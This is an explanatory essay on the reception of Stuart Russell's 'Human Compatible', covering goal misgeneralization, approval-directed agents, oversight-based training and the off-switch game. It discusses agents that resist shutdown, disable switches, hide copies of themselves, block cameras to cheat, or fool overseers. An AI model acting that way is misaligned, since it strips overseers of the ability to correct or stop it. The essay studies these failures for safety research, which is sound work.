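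In August 2019, two months before publication, the judges of the *Financial Times* and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award put *Human Compatible* on a longlist of sixteen, published in The Bookseller. The book did not reach the final six. According to McKinsey's *For your reading list*, three of the six were about the power of data, among them Shoshana Zuboff's book on surveillance by technology companies and Caroline Criado Perez's on data that leaves out women. Both books are about harms that were already happening, which Dihal wanted more people to write about.

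Within two years, the book had appeared in at least four languages. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) lists Ukrainian, Turkish, Korean and Japanese editions. There is also a German edition, which a German bookseller advertises with Sample's line from the *Guardian*. The translations show that publishers expected to sell copies, but they are little evidence of whether the book changed how anyone builds machines, which was what Russell wanted from his fellow researchers. Use in teaching would be somewhat better evidence, but nobody seems to have published a count of the universities that use *Human Compatible*, as there is for Russell's textbook.

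Some readers were the newcomers Russell hoped to reach. Lovelace (2021), in *Human compatible book review*, gave it five out of five and said it was the first book on AI he had read. On 10 July 2026 Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, showed 5,121 ratings with an average of about 4.04 out of 5. On 23 January it had shown 4,953, so the book was gaining an average of one rating a day nearly seven years after publication. Interest is steady, but most people who rate a book chose to read it, and a four-star rating could come from someone the argument persuaded or from someone who just enjoyed the humour.

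In November 2020, a Goodreads reader who posts as Manny described Russell's toy problem in which a robot lets its owner switch it off, and asked whether the result would still hold with billions of people who all want different things. He also drew on Russell's account of social media to argue that if algorithms can change what people want, a machine could technically satisfy their preferences and still do things that we would now find highly undesirable. He wasn't sure he believed in Russell's idea, but he thought it was better than anything else he had seen.

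## Those who shared the worry or the field and doubted the remedy

Longtime followers of the subject mostly accepted Russell's warning and focused on his proposal. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist behind the blog Slate Star Codex, was the most enthusiastic. In January 2020 he called the book important as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had served that purpose since 2014, but Bostrom was a philosopher and his scenarios were openly outlandish. Russell covered many of the same questions, and Alexander could imagine his own mother reading the book and nodding along.

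Alexander attributed this to the order of the argument. Russell starts with complaints people already have about AI, blames them on machines that do what they are told instead of what people want, then says future machines will have the same fault. Alexander had an "ick" reaction to this method because he thought some of the present-day harms were exaggerated and feared that people who noticed would stop believing the larger warning. Later experiments on social-media feeds found much smaller effects than Russell had claimed, which suggests Alexander was right to worry.

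Alexander found the remedy encouraging but didn't try to judge it, saying that the mathematics was controversial and that he had skipped it. He asked where a machine's prior would come from. Russell had admitted that no working machine could extend its own list of possible preferences, but added that current thinking about machine learning encompassed the general idea. Alexander found this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring".

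### Goals that arise in training

Rohin Shah agreed with Russell's change of aim, from machines that achieve their own objectives to machines that achieve ours, but disagreed about how people would build them. Russell expected breakthroughs in understanding language, accumulating knowledge, organising actions into hierarchies and deciding what to think about next, whereas Shah thought learning alone might be enough.

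In a comment, Shah described the kind of machine the book had brought to mind, stressing that the description was his and not Russell's. Programmers write the machine's explicit procedures for planning and causal reasoning, which anyone can inspect. Neural networks only supply the raw input, much as eyes do for a person. Engineers can put an objective into such a machine, so most of the problem is choosing the right one.

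A trained machine has no place where engineers can write in an objective. They reward good behaviour and adjust the network until it scores well, and several different goals may produce the same score. Suppose they give Robbie the robot 1 point whenever Harriet gets her coffee, and on all 1,000 training mornings she is sitting at the kitchen table. A robot that aims to bring Harriet coffee scores 1,000, but so does a robot that aims to put coffee on the kitchen table, even though the reward is correct. When Harriet later sits in the garden, the second robot delivers her coffee to the empty kitchen. If she had spent 50 of the training mornings in the garden, the second robot would have scored only 950 and training would have favoured the first.

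Four months before the book appeared, Hubinger and colleagues had named a version of this the inner alignment problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They worried that training could produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and that this objective might differ from the one its designers trained it on. They called their work "still only speculative".

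Experiments soon followed. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used a video game in which the only reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to miss it and run to the end. A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), suggests how little the coin influenced the agent. After training on 100,000 levels, the agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that just kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%.

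A case in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) bears more directly on Russell. An agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points, although it could observe its rewards. A machine built on Russell's second principle would have treated those losses as evidence that it had misunderstood its task. In another test, the researchers showed a language model ten examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6, although the sum had no unknowns.

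Training Robbie on assistance games would not avoid the problem. Engineers could have him play thousands of games with simulated Harriets and reward him for satisfying each Harriet's hidden preferences. He might learn to defer to Harriet because he wants what she wants, or he might learn only habits of deference that were rewarded in those games. Only the first kind of deference can be relied on in new situations. Russell's mathematics describes how an ideal player would behave but doesn't show whether training would produce one.

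According to a reader of Shah's newsletter, the book has only one paragraph on controlling a finished machine that nobody understands. Russell says there that if this were the task, "we would be toast", and he dismisses methods guaranteed to produce such machines, like simulated evolution, as obviously a bad idea. Shah was right about the route AI development would take. Companies have since built their most capable systems mainly by training large neural networks, which even their makers only partly understand.

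Varied training helps. In the coin game, the more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the less likely agents were to ignore it. But nobody can vary everything, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training may produce the wrong goal whenever the training environment is ambiguous between goals.

The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs. About 90% of the time, a simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often, so the agents had fairly coherent preferences that nobody had specified. Preferences from the first stage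 survived the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded. The researchers could predict much of this from the training history, so engineers may be able to anticipate it.

Shah's objection is now a standard part of the field. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) name flawed specifications and misgeneralised goals as the two possible sources of misalignment. Their co-authors at Google DeepMind include Anca Dragan, who co-founded Russell's centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin game to explain misgeneralised goals. But the clearest demonstrations still come from games and mazes, and we can't infer from them how much of the largest models' misbehaviour has this cause.

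### Turner's approval-directed alternative

Alex Turner had spent two summers at Russell's centre and thought the book a key tool for outreach. In *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019) he objected that the approach needs "component after component" to be nearly right. Robbie needs a good model of what Harriet believes, how she makes mistakes and what she might want. (Turner also raised fully updated deference, the worry that a machine which has learned all it can will stop deferring.)

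Robbie also has to know which part of the world is Harriet. His engineers have to specify in advance which part of his picture of the world to serve, but he forms that picture as he learns. Suppose he counts everything sent from her phone as her behaviour. Her calendar sends automatic reminders all day, so he concludes that she loves meetings and books more of them. Turner feared that a small error like this could end in tragedy, because the machine would be working out the "preferences" of something that isn't a person.

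He thought an *approval-directed agent*, an idea the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had proposed in 2014, would be sturdier. Before each action, Robbie estimates how highly Harriet would rate each option if she considered it at length, and he takes the one with the highest expected rating. At the café, he might predict 8 out of 10 for waiting in the queue, 3 for cutting across the neighbour's seedlings, 1 for setting off the fire alarm and 0 for disabling Harriet, so he waits. The coffee matters only as far as it affects her rating, whereas in Russell's coffee calculation, disabling her was worthwhile because it made the coffee more certain.

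Turner mainly argued that a wrong model does more harm in an assistance game than in an approval-directed agent. If an assistance-game Robbie has the wrong idea of what Harriet could want, he pursues that idea with all his ability and may dismiss her refusals as mistakes. If an approval-directed Robbie slightly misjudges her ratings, the result is a minor failure, such as bringing her lukewarm coffee.

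A commenter replied that this agent needs a model of Harriet as well, and has to learn what "considered at length" means. Turner answered that errors there would reduce performance without causing disaster, and that Robbie would only have to imitate Harriet's ratings from examples, not locate her in the world. Another commenter pointed out that if Harriet would dislike learning some fact, an agent guided by her approval has a reason to hide it.

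Turner's answer works when prediction errors are small and the options are ordinary. But an agent that always takes the option with the highest predicted rating tends to pick one it has greatly overrated. Suppose Robbie has 1,000 options, each really worth 5, and his predictions can be wrong by up to 3 in either direction. He will probably choose an option that he rates close to 8 but that is worth only 5. This does no harm if the options are all ways of making coffee, but if they include every possible three-paragraph message to Harriet, the highest-rated message may be one that would fool her. By 2022 Turner had come to oppose approval-directed agents for this reason.

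In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, tested a method related to Christiano's idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of immediate and expected later rewards. Their method replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. Ordinary training might teach Robbie to cover the kitchen camera today so that he can cheat tomorrow, but with their method he would be rewarded for covering it only if the overseer thought it was a good idea.

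In three test settings, ordinary training taught agents to cheat over several steps, and the new method prevented this even when the overseer's judgement was imperfect. Cheating returned when the overseer's approval depended on an action's actual outcome. The method also does not prevent single-step cheating, and the agent can still gain by fooling the overseer. An agent trained this way would also be unlikely to find a brilliant move if its overseer couldn't see the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of the time.

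Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, looked at what happens when the approval itself has to be learned. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but it could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. The table gives the share of runs that ended each way.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
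| Exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

This result fits Turner's prediction of graceful failure, in which an agent becomes useless before it becomes dangerous, but it is weak evidence for it. Heath trained the learned-approval agents for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original work, so they had barely learned the task and had little chance to learn the cheat.

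### Could Russell's design compete?

Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, reviewed Russell's book in January 2020 and was fairly convinced that machines built on the three principles would be relatively safe. But he doubted that they could be built easily enough to compete with less safe ones. He guessed that the principles had "something like a 5% or 10% chance" of being a good solution, which he thought enough to justify a fair amount of research.

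McCluskey pointed out that engineers knew how to train a machine on examples of correct answers or on a measurable reward, but not how to give it an objective defined in terms of "human" or "preference" before it had learned what those words mean. Using the machine's own predictions as a stand-in could backfire. A naive machine might predict that King Midas will be happier if everything he touches turns to gold. If that prediction becomes its objective, the machine will resist learning that he regrets the wish.

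McCluskey wondered whether a machine could begin with an easier objective and switch once it understood the concepts. Developers now do something like this. As Brown and Young describe, they first train a model on large amounts of data, then use human feedback to shape its behavior. His first difficulty therefore looks much less serious than it did in 2020. The switch may still go wrong, because early goals survived later training in the maze experiments.

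Russell answered the worry about competition by saying he expected people to pay for machines that learn their preferences, and Shah said he would pay a lot for an assistant that scheduled his meetings the way he likes. But customers would pay just as readily for a machine that learned their scheduling preferences and otherwise pursued a fixed objective, so the market doesn't necessarily reward the uncertainty that is supposed to make Russell's design safe.

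### Was it too early?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought Russell was asking for far too much. In *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), Hanson noted that Russell asks for much more in some places than in others. Russell quotes Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem without anyone panicking, but he also wants to steer the whole field in "a radically new direction". Hanson took this to mean that all automated decisions would have to use a model of everything that every human wants, and gave the example of a GPS that minimises travel time.

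Russell doesn't go that far. In a passage Hanson quotes, Russell says the standard model worked well while machines were stupid and had a limited scope of action. A GPS, for example, can keep its fixed objective. But for machines with wide powers, the demand is as large as Hanson says, and a couple of bright people could not meet it.

Hanson, who also saw little wrong with machines loyal to one owner, suggested that such wide powers might never be needed. He pointed to Eric Drexler's proposal for many separate AI services, each with a narrow job. McCluskey thought that if this was a good route to human-level AI, developers would reach it that way before they had built Russell's machines. Drexler's design might still be safer, but developers have not so far chosen it on their own. The leading companies instead sell general models that write code, prove theorems and answer medical questions.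 Fortune reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026) that OpenAI's personal agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects.

Hanson's case for waiting depended on his forecast. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), recorded a month before the book came out, he put human-level AI at least a century away, perhaps several centuries. He compared early safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. He argued that people who wait know more and have more resources, and that there would be plenty of warning because most innovation consists of many small steps.

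Seven years later the forecast looks badly wrong. The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI in November 2026. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3%. Hanson may have been right that progress comes mostly in small steps, but it has been fast.

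He had proposed measuring progress by the automation of American jobs, and the change looks smaller on economic measures. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This is weak evidence about what the machines can do, because businesses can take years to reorganise around a new technology.

Russell also guessed that it would take a long time, "say eighty years", or until about 2099, and called this considerably more conservative than the typical AI researcher's view. His guess has not been proved wrong, since AI agents fail most freelance projects and so are not superhuman in almost every domain. But he based it on the need for several major breakthroughs, including language understanding, and machine learning has already supplied much of that. This mistake does not hurt his argument,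 which was that work should start early because nobody knew how long it would take. A nearer deadline makes an early start more urgent, but it weakens Hanson's argument, which depended on the deadline being far away.

Hanson told AI Impacts that it makes sense to build up a field only just before you need it. By that rule, Russell's centre opened at about the right time, in 2016. The early abstract work wasn't wasted either. Christiano described approval-directed agents just over ten years before Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of them, and Hubinger and colleagues described inner alignment two years before the coin experiment. But until researchers had concrete systems to study, Turner and his commenters could only argue about which design would fail more gracefully, and Hanson was right that researchers would learn much more once they had such systems.

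He also expected clear signs of trouble before it was too late, and some have arrived. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during tests. It is less certain how much time such warnings leave. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

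## Does uncertainty keep a machine willing to be switched off?

Warnings are useful only if people can still act on them, most obviously by switching off a misbehaving machine. In the coffee calculation, Robbie would disable Harriet before she could switch him off. Russell's remedy is to make Robbie unsure what Harriet wants. If she then reaches for the switch, she probably knows something about her own preferences that he doesn't.

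Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this argument into a small assistance game. Suppose Robbie is thinking of booking Harriet a holiday. The booking is worth *u* to her, a number that only she knows and that is negative if she would hate it. Robbie moves first and has three options:

- He can book the holiday at once, bypassing the off switch.
- He can switch himself off, which is worth 0.
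- He can tell Harriet his plan and wait. She then either lets him go ahead, which is worth *u*, or switches him off, which is worth 0.

Suppose Robbie thinks *u* is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking at once has an expected value of 10, the midpoint. If he waits, a rational Harriet will let him go ahead only when *u* is above 0. The chance of that is 0.6, and *u* then averages 30. Robbie should therefore wait, since waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

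In general, acting is worth the expected value of *u*, and waiting is worth the expected value of the larger of *u* and 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or shutting down, and it is strictly better whenever Robbie thinks *u* could be either positive or negative, even if he is 99 percent sure that Harriet will like the holiday. The gain of 8 in the example comes from the bad bookings she stops, which have a probability of 0.4 and an average value of −20.

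Robbie waits because he learns something from Harriet's decision. Suppose that power cuts, instead of Harriet, switched him off 40 percent of the time. Waiting would then be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and he would do better to book at once. So he has a reason to protect himself against power cuts but not against Harriet, whereas a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to protect itself against both. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise states that the result doesn't cover a machine that treats its goal as settled and regards human intervention as mere interference.

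### When Harriet makes mistakes

Real people sometimes choose wrongly, so suppose Harriet does so with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. When she errs, she blocks the good bookings, which would have contributed 18, and approves the bad ones, which contribute −8. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*. This falls below 10, the value of acting, once *e* passes about 0.31.

The limit depends on what Robbie believes about *u*.

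| Robbie's range for *u* | Value of acting | Value of waiting | He stops waiting when *e* passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 − 26*e* | 0.31 |
| −5 to +15 | 5 | 5.625 − 6.25*e* | 0.10 |
| 0 to +20 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0 |

As Robbie becomes surer that Harriet will like his plan, he tolerates fewer mistakes from her. In the last row he is certain that *u* isn't negative, so waiting gains him nothing if she never errs and leaves him worse off if she does. Russell doesn't consider this a flaw in itself, because the same confidence lets a self-driving car ignore a small child who reaches for the switch.

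Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model of error in which Harriet is more likely to be wrong when little is at stake. She lets Robbie go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, she wrongly approves a booking worth −5 about 38 percent of the time, but one worth −40 less than 2 percent of the time. With Robbie's first set of beliefs, she is wrong in about 14 percent of cases overall, and waiting for her is still worth about 16.5. If she were wrong just as often overall, but equally likely to err on large and small matters, waiting would be worth about 14.4.

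Designers can't solve the problem by making Robbie doubt everything. Suppose *u* really ranges from −5 to +15 and Harriet errs 20 percent of the time. Acting is then worth 5 and waiting 4.375. If his designers have made Robbie believe in the wider range, he will wait, and Harriet will lose an average of 0.625 each time. In the paper's simulations, Robbie was most useful when his uncertainty matched the evidence he had, and extra doubt did more harm when he had more actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what Harriet likes couldn't pick a sensible holiday to propose.

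But having no uncertainty is worse. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a robot will remain under a fallible person's supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants. A standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate doesn't do this. If it estimates the value of its action, *u*, at 10, then waiting for a person who errs even 1 percent of the time has a lower expected value than acting.

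They also found that a robot can mistake indecision for error. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, with no option to say that the answers can't be compared. Suppose Harriet can't rank the answers in 40 percent of these questions and picks at random. If Robbie assumes she always has a ranking, he will conclude that she got half of those questions wrong, which is 20 percent of the total. In the case shown in the second row of the table, that is enough to stop him waiting, although she has made no mistakes.

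### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

So far, Robbie's uncertainty about Harriet has been sensible. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens when a programmer makes an error in Robbie's beliefs.

In his example, Robbie can do a safe job worth 1 to Harriet or a risky job worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only Harriet knows which. The risky job is therefore worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10 percent chance that the programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case Robbie thinks the job is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so he does the risky job whatever Harriet tells him. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of cases, and in those Harriet gets −50. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in every other case, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, so she would be better off without a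 robot.

Giving Harriet an off switch doesn't help. The faulty Robbie is uncertain about θ, as Russell recommends, and he takes her orders as evidence about it. But no value of θ would make stopping the right choice, so he carries on.

Carey then tried several fixes. If engineers hard-wire Robbie to stop when told, Harriet can order the safe job and switch him off if he starts the risky one. This has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the losses return if he can find a way to do the job without passing the point where the switch works. Giving him a large reward for shutting down makes a healthy Robbie shut down too, which makes him useless. A reward exactly equal to what he expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves him slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves him slightly better off, for instance because he can reuse the switch's parts.

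Smitha Milli and others at Russell's centre had proposed a test for faulty beliefs. Robbie would obey orders for a trial period, and if his model of Harriet couldn't predict them, he would defer to her from then on. Carey replied that a robot might confuse two actions, one of which might be shutting down. It would then predict every order perfectly and still carry out the wrong action.

The off-switch game's theorem is correct, but it assumes that Robbie's beliefs are sound, and people want a switch mainly in case something in the machine is faulty. Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work despite large errors in the rest of the system. Robbie would also need a slight incentive to keep the module, and Carey thought that researchers could probably design such a machine within Russell's framework.

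### Fully updated deference

In *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises an objection that doesn't depend on a typing error. He argues that a machine which defers because it has something to learn will prefer to learn it and then stop deferring.

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander used paperclips to explain the argument. Suppose the robot Robbie thinks Harriet wants the world filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. He starts making blue paperclips, and she lunges for the off switch. He concludes that she doesn't want blue paperclips, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples.

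If the right product scores 1 and the wrong one 0, Robbie can expect 0.5 by guessing. If he lets Harriet switch him off and do the work herself, he might expect 0.6, because she is slower than he is but knows what she wants. Letting her do so is therefore better than guessing. But he could also refuse to be switched off, ask her favourite colour, and then make the right product himself for a score close to 1.

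This would be fine if Harriet wanted paperclips or staples. If she wants a garden, which isn't on Robbie's list, he will learn that her favourite colour is red and bury the garden in red paperclips. He can also become dangerous before he finishes learning. If he can foresee that he will know enough later, he has a reason to protect himself while he is still uncertain.

Yudkowsky considers several solutions and rejects them. Making Robbie believe that he can't learn any more from watching Harriet wouldn't work, because Robbie defers to her only if he thinks her behaviour reflects what she really wants, and if it does, he can learn from it. If it doesn't, he has no reason to expect her to do better than he would. Giving him doubts that no evidence could settle wouldn't work either, because they would average out into a fixed objective, as they did on his last move in the paperclip game. Yudkowsky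 would like a machine that expects its own conclusions to be wrong even after it has taken that expectation into account, but thinks this may require a new idea.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded part of this in the original paper. In the off-switch game, Harriet's decision is the only evidence Robbie can get. With other sources of information, they acknowledged, Robbie might disable the switch, find out what he needs to know and only then decide whether to act.

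### What happens after the switch

Rohin Shah pointed out that the off-switch game ends once Harriet has made her choice, whereas a real machine that avoids shutdown keeps interacting with people. If Robbie is fairly sure that doing nothing is harmless, his best plan may be to disable the switch, do nothing, and watch Harriet until he understands why she wanted him off. Shah wasn't entirely happy with this outcome but didn't consider it a catastrophe. He thought a really bad outcome would require Robbie to become confident of something false.

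Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, studied a game with 100 rounds. In one example, a robot, Robbie, can water the plants or prune them for a human, Harriet. He proposes watering, and in the first round she tells him to shut down. He correctly infers that watering is bad. But if pruning is worth 1 a round to her, she could still gain 99 over the remaining rounds, so he ignores the order, sits idle and proposes pruning in the next round.

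The problem arises partly because Harriet can say only "go ahead" or "shut down". Freedman and Gleave added a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves Robbie on. If she tells him to shut down when she could have said "wait", he can infer that nothing he might do would be worthwhile, so he has no reason to resist.

In longer games, a plan with many steps is harder to judge, so Harriet will make more mistakes, and a Robbie who knows this will trust her less. He could ask about each small step instead, but every question takes up her time. If answering lowers her payoff by 1, waiting for a perfect Harriet would be worth 17 in the first row of the table, so asking is still worthwhile. In the second row, waiting would be worth 4.625, which is less than the 5 from acting. Small steps are also not always easier to judge. A commenter gave the example of a person approving data sent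 over the internet bit by bit, with no idea what the whole message would do.

In most of Freedman and Gleave's cases, a disobedient Robbie paused or gathered more information, and was unlikely to carry out the plan Harriet had rejected. They took this as a sign that deference might fail gracefully. That supports Shah's milder reading, but Robbie had no false beliefs in these examples. If he had been programmed with the misplaced plus sign from Carey's example, he would have gone ahead with the plan.

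### Three replies and what they cost

Russell's main reply is that Robbie should never give any possible preference a probability of zero. In the 2022 exchange that Alexander published, Russell said that Yudkowsky's argument works only if someone has built a machine that rules out everything except paperclips. If Robbie thought it even slightly possible that Harriet wanted a garden, her behaviour would fit that preference better and better.

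This is true, but evidence takes time to accumulate. Suppose Robbie starts by giving the garden a probability of one in a million, and each refusal from Harriet is nine times as likely if she wants a garden as if she wants paperclips. He will need seven refusals before he thinks the garden more likely than not. That is tolerable if he is offering her single paperclips, but not if his first mistake is irreversible. A generous prior doesn't help either if Robbie misreads the evidence. If he takes every refusal for a slip of the hand, he will learn nothing from a thousand of them. Neth (2025) similarly argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a machine that values learning may still not be certain to learn what people prefer, and that some machines might not value learning at all. The theorem covers machines that maximise expected value, and training may not produce one.

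Nobody can list every possible preference in advance, so Russell also proposes in his book that the list should grow. Robbie would begin with simple hypotheses about Harriet and add more complicated ones when those explained her behaviour badly. In the limit, he would consider every hypothesis a computer could represent. Shah thought this could work in principle but saw two practical obstacles: the computation may be infeasible, and it isn't clear how the method would handle preferences that change over time. Carey had made the first point in 2017, arguing that engineers would have to rely on approximations, each of which could introduce the kind of error an off switch is supposed to catch.

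The remaining reply is to accept the objection. If Robbie has learned Harriet's preferences correctly, he doesn't need to defer to her, because he will already be doing what she wants. Shah argues that a machine with nothing left to learn should know that people don't like being killed. Alex Turner thought the book dealt with only part of the problem, since even a well-designed Robbie would eventually predict everything Harriet would do and stop letting her correct him. He allowed that this might be fine if people were really confident that Robbie had learned her true preferences.

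They would need to be very confident, because Harriet could no longer use the switch to check. If Robbie were certain, he would refuse to be switched off whether he was right or wrong, and either way he would say it was for her own good.

Russell told Alexander that perfection isn't necessary. If Robbie's final estimate of Harriet's preferences is off by 0.1 percent, so that she gets at least 99.9 percent of the value she could have had, she will still do far better than she could alone. This is true, but it measures the error by how much value Harriet loses, and she can lose almost all of it if Robbie leaves out one thing she cares about. Yudkowsky expected errors of that size. He thought that any learning rule people knew how to write down would settle on an objective far from human values. He accepted that a perfect rule would produce a good machine, but said that if its designers had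 missed one line of code, the machine wouldn't let them add it later.

Alexander concluded that the two men disagreed about whether a machine could end up with a wrong picture of human preferences that no evidence would correct. This can happen in simple models. In one, Robbie's prior ruled out any value below 25 cents for a paperclip, and he became more confident in this mistake each time Harriet refused his trade. Russell can fairly reply that the prior was badly chosen, but people most need the off switch when they don't know they have made such a mistake.

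In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks that both sides underrate the effect of a plain request. Suppose Robbie sees a 1 percent chance that his plan will lose 1,000 and a 99 percent chance that it will gain 20. Its expected value is 9.8, so he would like to continue. If Harriet begs him to stop and this raises the chance of disaster to 10 percent, the expected value drops to −82. He should now want to be switched off, whether or not she can reach the switch. Thorstad notes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him. He argues that a machine would have to be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

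The argument shows that a machine can be far from perfect and still stop when it matters. It doesn't cover Carey's faulty Robbie, because no request could convince Robbie that the risky job is bad. Thorstad would say that nobody has shown that such machines are likely. That is a fair demand for evidence, but engineers designing an emergency stop normally plan for unlikely faults.

### When the machine sees what people cannot

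The original game also assumes that Harriet knows everything relevant to her choice. A capable machine may know things she doesn't, because it has read a contract, tested some software or seen the far side of a building. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, models a version in which each player sees only part of the situation.

In one of their examples, Robbie has code that will delete files from Harriet's computer. She knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and he knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

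| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If Robbie always asks, Harriet can't tell which type of code he has. On version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so she switches him off. On version 2.0, it would be worth 2 on average, so she lets him go ahead. Their average payoff over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If he runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. He therefore bypasses the switch when he has legacy code, even though Harriet is perfectly rational and he wants only what she wants.

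A player who knows everything the other knows can safely make all the decisions, and in the original game that player is Harriet. Garber and colleagues found that telling her more can make Robbie defer less. In their example, there are three operating systems, numbered 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When Harriet can see only the first digit, Robbie always asks her. When she can see the whole number, he asks about only one of the two types of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33, so she benefits from knowing more even though he consults her less.

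If Harriet knows that Robbie asks only about modern code, she can infer from his question that the code is modern. Letting the two communicate doesn't necessarily restore deference. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which one additional message takes Robbie from always asking to almost never asking. But if he can tell her everything he has seen, he can always leave the decision to her without loss.

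Harriet is better off in these games when Robbie bypasses her, but his behaviour becomes a problem if the payoffs leave out something she cares about. His superior knowledge then gives him more opportunities to act on the error. Garber and colleagues did not know how often such cases arise in practice. They kept the other favourable assumptions of the original game (a single round, a rational Harriet and no penalty for asking her), so their results show that relaxing one assumption can break the guarantee.

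### Putting the switch first

Several researchers have since stopped relying on uncertainty alone and put deference directly into the machine's objective. An ordinary penalty for ignoring a shutdown order fails whenever the job is worth more than the penalty, so Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking options the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. Robbie first compares his options by whether they respect the shutdown order and considers the job's value only to break ties, so no job can be valuable enough to outweigh the order.

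Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five aims from first to last: deference, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and doing the task. He proves that a machine with this ranking defers in a single round of the off-switch game even when each player sees only part of the situation, and he extends the framework to games with many steps. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, works on constructing goals that give a machine no reward for avoiding correction or shutdown.

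These designs answer Yudkowsky more directly than a better prior does, because Robbie's deference no longer depends on having something to learn. But they lose the elegance of Russell's idea, in which deference follows from wanting to help. Like LeCun's safeguards, they also face the difficulty of specifying what counts as obeying. For example, it must count as disobedience if Robbie hides a copy of himself on another computer and then lets Harriet switch off the original.

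A machine that always obeys the off switch will also obey mistaken orders. In the last row of the first table, where every plan is at least harmless, Harriet would lose 1 of the 10 she could have had if she erred 10 percent of the time. A child alone in a self-driving car could lose much more from a mistaken order, so the machine would need another rule about whose orders to obey.

Another design makes the machine indifferent to how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and others trained agents to collect coins in small mazes, where pressing a button postpones the shutdown. Thorstad describes a maze in which an ordinary agent learns to press the button to gain time to collect both coins. An agent trained to be indifferent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. This removes a motive for resisting shutdown, but it loses more when the unfinished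 work is more valuable. Thorstad argues that nobody can say whether the loss is justified without better evidence of how often machines would otherwise resist.

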